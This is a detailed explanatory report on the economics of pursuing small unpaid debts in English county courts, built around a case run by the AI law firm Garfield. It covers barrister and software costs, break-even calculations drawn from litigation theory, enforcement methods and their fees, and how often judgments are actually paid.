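So few claims by Garfield users were defended that very few users have needed the part of the service that saves thousands of pounds. For most of the others, the nearest alternative was a £60 letter from a firm like Wards, or a letter they wrote themselves. Britton Time's *debt recovery solicitors* warns that in many cases "it may not be worth paying professional fees" for smaller debts, and the firm charges from £900 plus VAT to issue a claim. A creditor who had seen only prices like that might reasonably have given up without learning that cheaper solicitors existed.

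### Whether others could hire a barrister at Li's price

Li usually charges £200 an hour, so two seven-hour days of preparation and a three-hour hearing would have cost £3,400. He charged under £1,000, or less than £59 an hour for the 17 hours. That is far below the £200 to £350 an hour before VAT that Saunders Law expects barristers to charge in debt cases.

His fee is much less unusual as a price for the hearing. Barristers commonly charge a single brief fee for a short hearing, covering preparation and time in court. Fosters puts this fee at £500 to £750 plus VAT for a junior or trainee barrister at a small claims hearing of about three hours. Li may have charged more than that, but Taquidir got a bargain because he spent so much time on her case.

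Most claimants could not expect that much time for the money. At £200 an hour, a £750 fee pays for three hours in court and 45 minutes of preparation, too little to read a bundle of 150 to 200 pages properly. A junior willing to work for £100 an hour could prepare for four and a half hours. The Fosters estimate also assumes no counterclaim, so a barrister might reasonably ask for more in a case with seven witnesses and claims in both directions.

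Li had reasons to accept a low hourly return. He got to run a case himself, and Young told Legal Futures that three hours in front of a judge is "incredibly useful" for a junior barrister. The first trial for an AI law firm was also likely to attract publicity, a benefit that the barrister in the tenth such trial won't have.

New barristers need experience and income, and short county court hearings are an ordinary way to get both. Fees this low therefore don't depend entirely on barristers' goodwill, though a Legal Cheek reader argued that they do. But Taquidir had Young's contacts to help her find a barrister who would prepare so thoroughly. Young said in 2025 that Garfield planned to offer junior barristers for hearings as part of its service. The price of that service, and the preparation it includes, would be much better evidence than her case of what an ordinary claimant can get.

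For now, it seems sensible to budget £600 to £900 including VAT for a straightforward hearing and over £1,000 for one like Taquidir's. A claimant should also ask how many hours of preparation the fee covers.

### Cheaper ways to pursue the debt

The Small Business Commissioner helps with payment disputes for free. According to O'Sullivan, the government plans to give the Commissioner greater powers to investigate and adjudicate these disputes, and to cap payment terms at 60 days. A free decision on a disputed invoice could save a creditor court fees and the cost of a barrister, but its value would depend on who qualifies and whether the decision binds the customer. The existing complaints scheme is for small suppliers with larger customers, so a freelancer owed money by another small business may not be able to use it.

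Acting alone costs only the court fees, which are £801 for a £7,000 claim that goes to trial. A litigant in person who wants some advice can add a Which? legal subscription. It normally costs £99 a year but was half price until the end of September 2026 (Which?, *How to use the small claims court*).

For Taquidir, the time needed to run the case herself would have been a bigger burden than the money. If an experienced solicitor needs 15 to 25 hours to prepare a case like hers, a beginner could easily need twice as many. Young thinks saving time is a bigger benefit of Garfield than saving money. If Garfield saved Taquidir 30 hours, the £300 of its fee that she could not recover works out at £10 for each hour saved. She still had to gather the messages and invoices herself, as she would have by any of these routes.

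A general chatbot can draft the same kinds of document for free or on a subscription, which has typically been about £20 a month. Subscribing from July 2025, when Taquidir first used Garfield, through her trial in May 2026 would have cost about £220, a little over half of Garfield's bill. Subscribing only in the months when she had something to write would have cost less.

The chatbot route takes more of the user's own work. O'Sullivan advises people to check how the service stores and uses their data, and to remove names, addresses and account numbers from documents before uploading them. The claimant then has to put the correct details back into papers where a mistake could matter. One anonymous Legal Cheek reader said that a small technology company had spent 12 to 24 hours using ChatGPT to fend off a copyright complaint. At £25 an hour, that time would have been worth £300 to £600, about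 the same as Garfield's bill. However, that was a different sort of dispute, and people whose attempts failed are less likely to post about them.

JustClaim is Garfield's closest rival on price. Its *Pricing* lists £39 to £99 for the claim form and particulars, depending on the size of the claim, and £15 for a letter before claim. A request for default judgment costs another £39, or £69 if the customer filed the claim some other way. These prices include VAT. For a £7,000 debt, the three documents cost £153, compared with £240 at Wards.

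JustClaim's *Simple, transparent pricing* describes the letter as part of the £39 to £99 fee, which would bring the total down to £138. JustClaim also promises that a solicitor will review the documents before they reach the court. It prepares claims that are too large for Garfield, and charges no more than £99 even for a £100,000 claim. But it treats its fee as separate from the court claim, so the customer is unlikely to recover it from the debtor.

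Its price list also doesn't include responses to a defence, witness statements or trial bundles. A customer whose debtor disputes the claim would have to prepare those documents herself or pay a solicitor by the hour.

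## When a debt becomes worth pursuing

The law firm Foot Anstey says in *Garfield AI's first court victory* (2026) that cheaper preparation could make it worthwhile to pursue low-value debts that many freelancers and small firms now write off. Whether a claim is worthwhile for a particular creditor depends on the size of the debt, the cost of the claim, and how likely she is to win and then get paid.

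### The break-even debt

The calculation uses five quantities:

- D, the debt, including any interest and compensation in the claim;
- F, the court fees, which the loser has to repay if the claimant wins;
- C, the irrecoverable costs, chiefly the fees of a law firm and a barrister;
- p, the chance of winning;
- q, the chance of collecting the money after a win.

The claimant pays F and C whatever happens. She receives D + F only if she wins and then collects, and the chance of both is p × q. Her expected gain, meaning the average result if she could bring the same claim many times, is therefore:

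Expected gain = pq(D + F) − F − C

She breaks even when this equals zero. Solving for D gives the smallest debt worth pursuing:

Break-even debt = (F + C) ÷ pq − F

For a £7,000 claim that goes to trial, F is £801. Suppose the creditor has a 70% chance of winning and a 60% chance of collecting if she wins. These odds are illustrative, and the chance of collecting varies a lot between debtors. Her chance of both winning and collecting is 0.42, so on average she would receive 0.42 × £7,801, or £3,276.

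| How she runs the claim | Irrecoverable costs | Expected gain on £7,000 | Break-even debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, speaking for herself | £400 | £2,075 | £1,233 |
| Software and a barrister | £1,400 | £1,075 | £4,094 |
| Solicitor and barrister | £4,000 | −£1,525 | None up to £10,000 |

The first two rows use Taquidir's costs. The £4,000 lawyers' bill is fairly modest for a defended claim, since The Lawyer Portal puts the claim form and particulars alone at around £2,500 when the debtor disputes the debt. The table leaves out the fixed £100 or so that a winner can recover towards legal fees, which would add about £42 to each expected gain.

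Each break-even figure uses the court fees for its own band. With the £801 fee, the first would be £2,059, but a claim of that size costs only £296 in court fees. In the last row, the formula gives £10,630, which is over the limit for the small claims track, so at these odds no small claim justifies spending £4,000 on lawyers, even though the creditor will probably win.

Making the loser pay both sides' legal costs would not make this claim worth pursuing. *Suit and Settlement Vs. Trial* (Shavell, 1981) analyses how different ways of allocating those costs affect the decision to sue. If each side spent £4,000 and the loser owed both bills, the creditor would still lose £1,045 on average, because she would recover her own costs only 42% of the time and would have to pay her opponent's 30% of the time.

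The average also doesn't show how much she could lose. With software and a barrister, she has a 42% chance of ending up £5,600 ahead and a 58% chance of ending up £2,201 behind. Shavell notes in *Economic Analysis of Litigation and the Legal Process* (2003) that people who dislike risk are less likely to sue. A freelancer who couldn't pay her rent after losing £2,201 might sensibly decide not to sue, but a company with fifty such invoices should pursue them.

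The issue fee rises by £250 once a claim exceeds £5,000. She can expect to recover only 42% of that increase, so claiming £5,001 instead of £5,000 makes her about £145 worse off. At these odds, a creditor owed between £5,000 and about £5,345 would do better to claim exactly £5,000 and give up the rest.

### Better and worse odds

The next table shows how the break-even debt changes with the chances of winning and collecting.

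| Chance of winning | Chance of collecting | £400 of costs | £1,400 of costs | £4,000 of costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | £530 | £1,798 | £5,126 |
| 70% | 90% | £726 | £2,396 | £6,820 |
| 70% | 60% | £1,233 | £4,094 | None |
| 50% | 60% | £2,024 | £6,536 | None |
| 70% | 30% | £3,978 | £9,680 | None |

Because the formula multiplies the two chances, doubt about whether the debtor can pay lowers the value of a claim as much as doubt about the evidence. A creditor with a signed contract and a nearly insolvent customer may have a worse claim than one who relies on WhatsApp messages against a profitable company. The top row also shows that conventional lawyers were affordable for some small claims. A creditor with a strong case against a solvent customer could spend £4,000 pursuing a £6,000 debt and still expect a net gain.

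These figures assume that she has the same chance of winning whoever helps her. If a barrister improves her chances, the extra money she can expect to recover offsets part of the fee. On the £7,000 claim, with a 60% chance of collecting, a £1,000 barrister has to raise her chance of winning by 21 percentage points to be worth hiring. That seems possible for someone like Taquidir, who was uneasy about arguing in her second language and faced a barrister. On a £3,000 claim, the barrister would have to add 51 points, which is hard to believe unless she would otherwise almost certainly lose.

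A solicitor is even harder to justify. The £4,000 route costs £2,600 more than software and a barrister, so the solicitor's preparation would have to raise the claimant's chance of winning by 56 percentage points to cover the difference. If she already has a 70% chance with the software, it can rise by at most 30.

### Time, counterclaims and waiting

C should include the claimant's own time. If she spends 20 hours on the case and values her time at £25 an hour, her expected gain with software and a barrister falls from £1,075 to £575. Her break-even debt rises from £4,094 to about £5,630, partly because the larger claim falls in a higher fee band. Each extra pound of cost raises the break-even debt by at least £2.38, because she collects only 42% of the time.

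Stress is harder to price, and some people would pay a good deal to avoid being cross-examined. Others value winning for its own sake. Taquidir cared more about having been taken advantage of than about the money, so a purely financial calculation would understate what the judgment was worth to her.

A counterclaim can make a sound claim not worth pursuing. If the customer counterclaims for £1,500, as Taquidir's reportedly did, and has a 20% chance of succeeding, the expected cost to her is about £316, including the £80 fee for bringing the counterclaim. That would reduce her gain from £1,075 to about £760. If she dropped her claim, the customer could still continue with the counterclaim. According to HM Courts and Tribunals Service, he would then have to pay the hearing fee himself, so he might not bother.

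Waiting for a trial also costs money. Legal Futures' *County court delays continue to fall, figures show* (2026) reports a median wait of 37.6 weeks in the first quarter of 2026, which later rose back to 41. Over 41 weeks, statutory interest at 12% adds about £660 to a £7,000 debt. This roughly makes up for the delay if she can borrow at 12%. If she relies on a credit card at 25%, the wait still costs her about £310 on average. The customer may also run out of money in the meantime, and every five-point fall in the chance of collecting reduces her expected gain by another £273.

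### Paying for one stage at a time

So far the calculation has assumed that every claim goes to trial. In practice, the creditor can send a letter, see what happens and then decide whether to spend more.

A £7.50 letter before claim for a £7,000 debt pays for itself on average if it raises the chance of getting the money by about 0.11 percentage points compared with sending another free reminder. For a £500 debt, it has to raise the chance by 1.5 points. Herrington Carmichael (2025) charges £200 for a letter that covers up to five undisputed invoices and includes insolvency searches. That letter has to raise the chance by about 3 points for a single £7,000 invoice and 40 points for a single £500 one.

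Legal IT Insider's *Garfield Law shares “£7k in 5 minutes” debt recovery* (2025) reports that Mayer Brown, a transport consultancy, recovered about £7,000 in unpaid invoices with a letter for which it paid Garfield £7.50. Garfield chose to publicise this case, so it does not show how often such letters succeed, and the debtor might have paid after one more phone call. But the recovery would pay for about 930 letters, so they would be worth sending even at a very low success rate.

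Legal IT Insider suggests that companies may now search their files for old invoices still within the six-year limit for suing. A letter is cheap enough to try even on a debt that a firm wrote off years ago. But a letter doesn't stop the six years from running, so a creditor near the deadline has to issue a claim or get the debtor to acknowledge the debt.

Issuing the claim is a bigger step because it costs £455 for a £7,000 debt. But most claims never reach trial. From October to December 2025, defendants contested only about one claim for every seven the county courts received, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Civil Justice Statistics Quarterly* (2026).

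If the customer doesn't respond, the creditor never pays the hearing fee or a barrister. If Garfield charges £207.50 up to default judgment, the top of its range, and she has a 60% chance of collecting, her expected gain on a £7,000 debt is about £3,800. On this route, she breaks even on a debt of between £120 and £380, depending on what Garfield charges for the court documents. The 60% may be too high, since a company that ignores court papers may have stopped trading. At 30%, her expected gain on the £7,000 debt would fall to about £1,600.

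When a defence arrives, the creditor should ignore what she has already spent and compare the remaining costs with what she can still expect to receive. Before the first letter, if she has a 60% chance of collecting, she needs a 47% chance of winning to justify spending the full £2,201 on software, barrister and court fees. By the time of the defence, she has spent about £512 on the letter, the claim and the issue fee, and a 36% chance of winning is enough to justify the rest. On the eve of the trial, with only the barrister left to pay, she needs a 21% chance. A claimant may therefore be acting sensibly when she continues with a case she would not have started.

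She can also learn about her chances from the defence. Suppose she puts them at 70%, based on a two-thirds chance that her case is strong, with a 95% chance of winning, and a one-third chance that it is weak, with a 20% chance. If the defence reveals which it is, she can drop a weak case and avoid an expected loss of about £750 from continuing. Since there is a one-third chance that the case is weak, the option to stop is worth about £250 before she starts. The Court of Appeal's decision in Orton's case protects this option. She should decide before the hearing fee is due, since the court does not refund it.

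### Why a demand needs a credible threat

A debtor loses nothing by ignoring a letter, so he has a reason to pay only if he thinks the creditor will otherwise sue. She will sue only if doing so would leave her better off. Shavell uses this reasoning to work out when two sides can settle. The claimant will accept anything above her expected gain from going to trial. The defendant will pay anything up to his expected loss at trial plus his own legal costs.

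Suppose the customer thinks there is a 30% chance that he will end up paying the £7,000 and the £801 in court fees, and he expects to spend £2,000 on lawyers. He should be willing to settle for up to £4,340. If the creditor has to spend £4,000 on lawyers, she can expect to lose £1,525 by suing, and a customer who knows this can refuse to offer anything. If she uses software and a barrister instead, her expected gain is £1,075, so her threat to sue is credible. Any settlement between £1,075 and £4,340 would then suit them both, so the cheaper preparation would have got her a settlement without a trial.

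Cheaper preparation can also prevent a settlement. A creditor who thinks she has a 90% chance of winning and collecting would accept as little as £2,220 if a trial meant paying £4,000 for lawyers. With software and a barrister, she would want at least £4,820, which is more than the customer will pay, so they go to trial. In Shavell's model, the two sides can settle unless her estimate of the expected judgment exceeds his by more than their combined trial costs, which cheaper preparation reduces. For debts this small, cheaper preparation probably makes settlement possible more often than it prevents it, since a £4,000 bill leaves most creditors with no credible threat.

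The later model in *Settlement of Litigation May Increase or Decrease Deterrence and Social Welfare* (Shavell, 2026) adds the condition that a credible threat is worth making only if the expected settlement exceeds the claimant's costs before trial. If a debtor would settle a £500 claim for £150 after receiving a letter, a £7.50 letter is worth sending but a £200 letter is not.

A claim may produce a settlement even when taking it to trial would lose the claimant money. Bebchuk (1996), in *A New Theory Concerning the Credibility and Success of Threats to Sue*, explains how this can happen when the claimant pays her costs in stages. In his example, the expected judgment is 100 and each side's costs are 140. If she had to pay all 140 at once, she would not sue. But if she pays 70 now and 70 later, after the first payment she can spend 70 to get 100, so her threat to continue is credible. A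 defendant who foresees this may settle at the start.

The same pattern appears in a disputed £1,000 debt at Garfield's prices. With £400 for the software, £155 in court fees and a 42% chance of winning, a claimant who goes to trial loses £70 on average. But once she has spent £127.50 on the letter, the claim and the issue fee, she can expect to gain £58 by continuing. Charging for each document separately creates more points at which continuing can become worthwhile. Bebchuk (1996), in *On Divisibility and Credibility*, finds that dividing costs more finely can help a claimant's bargaining position and never hurts it.

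Schwartz and Wickelgren (2007), in *Advantage Defendant*, dispute this. Bebchuk's result relies on each side having an equal chance of making a take-it-or-leave-it offer. In real negotiations, they argue, the defendant can always make a counter-offer. In the £1,000 case, the debtor could wait until the claimant had spent her £127.50 and then offer £59, slightly more than she could expect from continuing. Knowing this, she would not spend the £127.50. Telephone mediation, where offers go back and forth, is closer to their model than to Bebchuk's. But their argument requires a debtor who is patient and knows the claimant's costs, and many real debtors probably just pay when they see a law firm's letter.

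In the same model, defendants can use staged costs to make a claimant drop a good claim. Suppose a claim is worth 200, and a defence that costs each side 140 would reduce its value to 100. The defence costs the defendant more than it saves, so he would not mount it if he had to pay all at once. But if both sides pay in two stages of 70, he can credibly begin, and the claimant expects to recover so little after her own costs that she drops the claim. If software cut her costs to 20 a stage and left his at 70, she would get a settlement of 60 by the same reasoning. Cheaper preparation therefore helps a creditor withstand an expensive defence or counterclaim, as well as make a threat.

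### The same arithmetic for weak claims

The same calculation applies to a claimant who deserves to lose. On a £7,000 claim with a 60% chance of collecting, someone who had to spend £4,000 on lawyers could not expect to profit even if she were certain to win. With software and a barrister, a 47% chance of winning is enough to make suing worthwhile, and with software alone, 26% is enough, so someone who thinks she will probably lose may still have a financial reason to sue.

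A claimant who would lose money by going to trial might still get a settlement. Bebchuk and Klement (2009) review six reasons for this in *Negative Expected-Value Suits*. One is that the defendant doesn't know which claimants are bluffing. In Shavell's example, 90% of claimants have lost 100 and would go to trial, while 10% have lost only 20 and would not. A trial costs each claimant 30 and the defendant 25. The defendant does best to offer everyone 70, so the bluffers get 70 even though they lost only 20. If more than 44% of claimants were bluffing, the defendant would do better to offer nothing.

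That limit matters for cheap letters. A law firm's letter used to show that the creditor had been willing to spend perhaps £100 or £200, but a £7.50 letter shows very little. If creditors send many of these letters for claims they would never take to court, debtors may learn to ignore them, which would hurt people with good claims. Garfield could counter this by becoming known for clients who follow through, since reputation is another of the six reasons. One trial in roughly 700 claims doesn't establish that reputation, and each client decides whether to continue.

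Shavell also describes a groundless claim that costs 10 to bring and 30 to defend. If the defendant would lose 100 by doing nothing, he may pay up to 30 to settle. English default judgments fit this example closely, because a defendant who ignores even a baseless claim will lose. But he pays no court fee to file a defence, and he can write one himself or with a chatbot. The claimant then has to spend more to continue. Shavell notes that the tactic works only when suing is cheap and defending is relatively expensive.

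Court fees discourage the weakest claims. Even if preparation cost nothing, a £7,000 claim with a 60% chance of collecting if it succeeded would need at least a 17% chance of winning to be worth bringing. Someone who sues with no prospect of success also risks a costs order for unreasonable behaviour. Garfield's software checks whether a debt appears valid before the client can proceed, which a general chatbot may not do.

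The best evidence for the objection comes from American federal courts. *The New Pro Se* used features of the writing to flag civil rights and other statutory complaints that AI had probably helped to draft. The flagged complaints cited more law, but courts dismissed 61.1% of them and 53.6% of the others, and the flagged complaints were no more likely to win. They also came more often from first-time filers, so persistent litigants did not file them all. The study does not show whether AI made the documents worse or encouraged people to bring weaker cases. An unpaid invoice is usually easier to prove than a civil rights violation, so the gap might be smaller for debts.

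More claims can benefit society even when they cost more than they recover. Shavell gives an example in which each accident causes a $1,000 loss and suing would cost the victim $3,000. Nobody sues, so the people causing the accidents have no reason to spend the $10 that would make accidents much rarer. If victims did sue, there would be so many fewer accidents that society would be better off. Similarly, a customer may pay small suppliers late because none of them can afford to sue, and one credible claim might make him pay the others on time. But a claimant ignores the costs she imposes on the defendant and the court, so Shavell concludes that there can be too many lawsuits as well as too few.

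### Which debts change

The software makes a much wider range of defended debts worth pursuing than paying £4,000 for lawyers does. At the illustrative odds, debts above about £4,100 are worth taking to trial with a barrister, and those between about £1,230 and £4,100 are worth it if the creditor argues the case herself.

That comparison overstates the software's benefit, because some solicitors charge much less for simple cases. One firm published a fixed price of £900 plus VAT for preparing a defended claim. If that price applied to smaller debts too, the break-even debt would be about £2,550 for a creditor who speaks for herself, and the software would make a difference mainly for debts between £1,230 and £2,550. A creditor who would have prepared the claim herself could already afford to sue for those debts, so the software mostly saves her time.

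*AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* models this choice formally. In its model, people abandon the smallest claims, handle mid-sized ones themselves and hire lawyers for the largest. When AI makes drafting easier, people handle more claims themselves, including some they would have abandoned and some they would have given to lawyers. The model has no court fees, so halving the cost of drafting halves the smallest claim worth bringing. In England, where claimants still pay court fees, halving the £400 would cut the break-even debt by 44%, from £1,233 to about £690.

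Court fees alone make a claim not worth pursuing only when the creditor is unlikely to win and collect. If preparation is free, a £7,000 claim breaks even when the creditor has about a 10% chance of doing both. A £400 claim needs a 21% chance because its fees are larger in proportion to the debt.

The barrister's fee is the bigger obstacle for small defended claims. At the illustrative odds, taking a £2,000 debt to trial with software alone has an expected gain of about £270, but adding a £1,000 barrister turns that into an expected loss of about £730. If a creditor cannot face speaking in court, cheaper documents don't make that debt worth a trial, although she can still send the letter and perhaps issue the claim in the hope that nobody defends it.

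## Getting paid after winning

A judgment orders the loser to pay, usually within 14 days, but the court does not collect the money. If the debtor misses the deadline, the creditor has to choose an enforcement method, apply for it and pay another fee. According to the government's guide *What to do if you have a judgment*, the court adds this fee to the debt but will not refund it if the attempt fails.

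No published account confirms that Tamires Camal Taquidir has received her money. O'Sullivan and Bar and Bench both wrote that she had recovered her fee, but neither gave evidence of payment. The Pioneer's *AI-Powered law firm wins court case against human lawyers in UK first* (2026) reports only "a favourable judgment". O'Sullivan's article appeared on 24 June, two days after Garfield announced the win, so the defendant may still have had time to pay.

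### The methods and their fees

Each method targets a different kind of asset. The fees below come from the Ministry of Justice's July 2026 list.

| Method | Court fee | What the creditor must know | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| County court bailiff (up to £5,000) | £96 | An address with goods worth selling | Long delays; goods are exempt, worthless or already seized |
| High Court enforcement officer (£600 or more) | £82 | The same | The same, and the creditor owes the officer a fee |
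| Third-party debt order | £139 | The debtor's bank, or someone who owes the debtor money | The account is empty or overdrawn |
| Attachment of earnings order | £139 | That the debtor has a job | The debtor is a company, self-employed or too poor |
| Charging order | £139 | Property or investments the debtor owns | Mortgages use up the value, or the debtor doesn't sell |
| Bankruptcy or winding-up petition | £352 plus a deposit | That the debtor owes enough to qualify | Other creditors take most of what is left |

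A county court bailiff asks for payment within seven days, then visits the debtor's home or business to look for goods to sell. High Court enforcement officers, who work for private firms, do a similar job and can collect most county court judgments of £600 or more. For judgments between £600 and £5,000, the creditor can choose either. Neither can take essential household items or a tradesman's tools, and goods often sell at auction for a fraction of their original price.

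The £5,000 limit applies to the whole sum the creditor wants to collect, including interest and costs. If the designer in the earlier example won by default, the café company would owe her a little over £4,800, and she could use either a county court bailiff or a High Court officer. If the case went to trial in June 2027, the company would owe about £5,500, and only a High Court officer could collect it. Taquidir's £7,000 would also require a High Court officer.

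High Court officers add their own fees to the debt. *Court fees*, a price list from a private enforcement firm called The Sheriffs Office, gives the rates from May 2026. On a £7,000 debt, a debtor who pays after the first letter owes another £79. If an officer has to visit, the fees rise to £714, and if the debtor then refuses or breaks a payment arrangement, they reach £1,234. By the time the officer sells goods, the fees total £2,219 before VAT. A debtor who has the money therefore has a strong reason to pay early. If the officer collects nothing, the creditor pays the £79 plus VAT, or about £177 including the court fee.

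A third-party debt order freezes money in the debtor's bank account until a judge decides whether the creditor can have it. It covers only what is in the account when the bank receives the order, so there may be very little to freeze if it arrives the day after payroll. The creditor can also seek an order against anyone else who owes the debtor money. A freelancer who has worked inside a business may know which customers owe it money, which an outsider would struggle to discover.

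Attachment of earnings can't be used against a company. When the debtor is an employee, their employer deducts a sum each payday, but the court may set very small instalments if the debtor's living costs are high. A charging order works like a mortgage, securing the debt on the debtor's property. The creditor normally waits until the debtor sells, which could take decades, but the creditor can sometimes ask the court to force a sale.

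Insolvency proceedings are mainly useful as a threat. A creditor can ask the court to make an individual bankrupt over a debt of £5,000 or more, or to wind up a company over a debt above £750. The creditor must pay a deposit, recently £1,500 for an individual and £2,600 for a company, and the total cost of petitioning against a company is nearly £3,000. A solvent company will usually pay the debt to avoid being wound up. If the company is insolvent, the creditor has spent that money and must still wait with other creditors to be paid. Advicenow, a legal information website, warns that in a bankruptcy the creditor's debt "could be at the end of a long list".

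An individual debtor can also get temporary protection from creditors under the Breathing Space scheme. According to *Enforce a judgment*, another government guide, a creditor cannot enforce a judgment while that protection lasts.

### Finding out what the debtor has

A creditor who doesn't know which method to use can pay £69 for an order that makes the debtor, or an officer if the debtor is a company, answer questions in court. CPAG, an anti-poverty charity, describes a 12-page questionnaire that the debtor must answer on oath. Someone who refuses to attend or answer can eventually go to prison.

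The Civil Justice Council's *Enforcement* (2025), the fullest recent review of the system, concludes that the procedure for questioning debtors rarely produces useful information. Creditors complained of long delays and of debtors who dodged questions or gave answers without evidence. Some said the procedure gave them "false hope".

The council suggests that the winner instead ask the judge, after a contested hearing, to question the defendant about his finances while he is still in the room. This would save the winner the £69 and months of waiting. Taquidir could not have done this on the day of her trial because the judge reserved judgment.

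### The effect on the debtor's credit record

Registry Trust, a non-profit company, keeps the official register of judgments, which lenders use to decide whether to give someone credit. An entry lasts six years. If the debtor pays within a month of the judgment, the entry comes off the register. If they pay later, the entry stays but shows the debt as satisfied.

This puts pressure on a business that buys on credit or a person who wants a mortgage. It has much less effect on a company whose owner plans to close it and start another.

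The register also treats defended claims differently from default judgments, which are entered automatically and so put pressure on the debtor to pay. After a contested hearing, an entry normally appears only if the judge orders payment by instalments or the creditor starts enforcement. Taquidir's opponent could therefore have missed the payment deadline without damaging his credit record until she started enforcement.

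### How many judgments debtors pay

On 1 July 2026 the register held 5,672,871 judgments, and only 11.7% of them, or 7.1% by value, were marked as satisfied, according to Registry Trust's *Q2 2026 Quarterly Statistics Book* (2026). Satisfied judgments averaged about £1,440 and unsatisfied ones about £2,500, so debtors seem less likely to clear large judgments. For judgments against businesses, the satisfied share was 11.5%.

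These figures understate how often creditors get their money, because they leave out debtors who paid within a month and had their entries removed from the register. In April to June 2026, 370,871 judgments were added to the register and 32,849 were cancelled, a category that includes early payment. If every cancellation was an early payment, debtors pay about 9% of judgments in the first month, and the overall share paid rises to about 20%.

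Some late payments are missing too. Registry Trust says many people don't realise they have to get the record updated themselves, through a slow, largely paper-based process. A judgment is marked "satisfied" only if it is paid in full, so a creditor who has received £6,000 of £7,000 counts the same as one who has received nothing. About 11% of the entries are for judgments made in 2026, so those debtors had only a few months to pay.

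The typical entry is also very different from a freelancer's invoice. The median judgment against a business is for £1,070, and five amounts, such as £257 and £497, account for 29% of these judgments. So many identical sums suggest that large claimants are pursuing standard charges in bulk, often against defendants who never respond. The register also covers other parts of the British Isles and Ireland, but 97.3% of the entries are from England and Wales.

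A creditor who checked her customer's finances before suing should do better than 20%, though how much better is unknown. The 60% chance of collecting used earlier to illustrate break-even debts may be optimistic.

There is even less evidence on which method works best. Official statistics include the number of warrants that send out county court bailiffs (56,000 in April to June 2025), but not how much money the bailiffs recover. The Civil Justice Council recommended that the court service start recording how often creditors use each method, how long it takes, how much is at stake and whether the debtor pays.

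In the meantime, the council had to rely on opinions. It received 46 written responses and held several webinars and a conference session. Creditors generally preferred High Court officers because they found county court bailiffs slow and hard to get updates from. Enforcement firms stand to gain from that preference, and their trade association had a seat on the working group. But the Bar Council, which represents barristers, also thought that a visit from a High Court officer worked best because it got the debtor to engage. Creditors found third-party debt orders cheap and good for small debts if they knew where the money was, and charging orders effective for large debts if the property had enough equity.

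The council blamed the bailiffs' delays on a lack of staff and money, and praised the bailiffs themselves. It also distinguished debtors who can't pay from those who won't. From anecdotal evidence, it thought most can't pay, though it had no data to confirm this. Faster enforcement would mainly help creditors whose debtors can pay but won't.

### What has changed since the 2025 report

The council's main proposal was a single digital court to enforce all judgments, with a shared record of each debtor's finances. It also wanted the government to bring into force Part 4 of the Tribunals, Courts and Enforcement Act 2007, which would let a creditor ask the court to get information about a debtor from government departments, banks and credit agencies instead of relying on the debtor's own answers. Part 4 was still not in force when the council reported in April 2025, and the government does not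 appear to have set a start date since.

The government has been more active on the conduct of enforcement agents. The Ministry of Justice consulted on regulating them in 2025, and the Civil Justice Council's *CJC Response to MOJ consultation on regulation of debt enforcement sector* (2025) backed legal powers for the Enforcement Conduct Board, an oversight body that relies on a voluntary industry levy. Such regulation protects debtors from aggressive agents but doesn't help creditors find a debtor's bank account.

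In July 2025, MPs on the Justice Committee called the county court "dysfunctional" and asked for an urgent and comprehensive review. The Ministry of Justice refused that October, saying it wanted to make improvements without further delay, according to Legal Futures' *MoJ rejects MPs’ call for “root-and-branch review” of county courts*.

The July 2026 fee rises also increased the cost of enforcement by £2 for a county court bailiff and £4 for a bank, wages or charging order.

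In *2025 Annual Statistics what the data tells us* (Dick), the chief executive of Registry Trust says it will add claimants' names to the register once the necessary legislation is in force. Researchers could then separate parking companies from small suppliers and find out how often each gets paid. He also wants bulk claimants to be required to report payments themselves.

### Where software could help

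It is unclear whether Garfield helps clients enforce a judgment. PC Pro's *Garfield AI no legal fat cats* (2025) says the service manages the small claims process "from beginning to end", but describes only the steps from reminder letters to the court bundle. Other published descriptions stop at about the same point, so clients should ask whether the fee covers anything after judgment.

The expert system that Garfield already uses for deadlines would also suit choosing an enforcement method. Suppose the café company owes the designer £5,500 after a trial. The company has no wages to deduct from, it rents its premises, so there is no building to charge, and the debt is too large for a county court bailiff. The designer's remaining options are a High Court enforcement officer, a claim on the company's bank account or a winding-up petition. A program could identify these options from a few facts,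 then fill in the right form. If the claim went through Money Claim Online, the creditor can usually request a bailiff on the same website.

Software could also check every day, at almost no cost, whether a debtor company has applied to be struck off the register at Companies House. The creditor can object, but only if she notices the application in time, and once the company no longer exists, she has nobody to enforce against. The software could also compare a director's answers under questioning with the company's filed accounts, which might catch some of the evasions that creditors complained about.

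Software can't lawfully look up a stranger's bank balance or employer, however, and Part 4 of the 2007 Act would do more to help creditors trace assets than a better language model would. Nor can software collect from a company with no assets, or from a person who has moved away and left no trace. A cheap tool that kept suggesting the next enforcement method could even add to a creditor's losses. A creditor who unsuccessfully tried a High Court officer, court questioning and a third-party debt order would lose about £385 on top of the original debt.

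### Checking the debtor before suing

The best time to find out that a customer can't pay is before issuing the claim. The council lists several sources that anyone can search first. Some are free, and others charge a small fee:

- Companies House shows whether a company is still active, whether its accounts are late and which lenders have a claim on its assets.
- The insolvency register shows whether an individual is bankrupt or has a formal arrangement with creditors.
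- The Insolvency and Companies List, part of the High Court, can show whether someone has already petitioned to wind up the company.
- The Land Registry shows who owns a property and whether it has a mortgage.
- The Attachment of Earnings Index shows whether other creditors are already taking money from a person's wages.

The creditor should also search the judgments register, which costs a fee per name. Several recent unsatisfied judgments are a very bad sign, because other people have already won against the customer and apparently not been paid. A clean record is only mildly reassuring, since defended judgments may not appear and the customer's other creditors may not have sued yet.

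She should check the address too. High Court officers told the council that many judgments are hard to enforce because the address on them seems to be wrong. The debtor may then never have received the claim, which gives him grounds to have a default judgment set aside. Court papers for a company can validly be sent to its registered office, but that may be an accountant's office with nothing to seize. She therefore also needs to know where the company trades.

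If the debt is large enough, she can pay an enquiry agent to look for assets and confirm the customer's address. For a smaller debt, the customer's past behaviour may be enough to go on. A company that paid her on time for two years and now disputes one invoice probably has money, while one that has stopped paying all its suppliers probably doesn't, even if its last accounts looked healthy.

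## Who gains, who is sued and what the courts can handle

### Garfield's record so far

By June 2026, users had started more than 600 claims on Garfield's platform, for sums between about £30 and £10,000. The firm told Legal Futures that it had "recovered or resolved" more than £500,000 for users in just over a year, or about £830 per claim started. In August, China Newsweek reported roughly 700 claims and said the great majority ended in payment or a negotiated settlement before reaching court.

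The average is a poor guide to an ordinary client's result, because seventy-two debts of £7,000 would be enough to reach £500,000 even if the other claims had produced nothing. "Resolved" is also vague, and could cover a part-payment, a promise to pay in instalments, or a claim the creditor dropped after learning that the customer had already paid.

The table compares the platform's record with the Ministry of Justice's figures for all county court claims.

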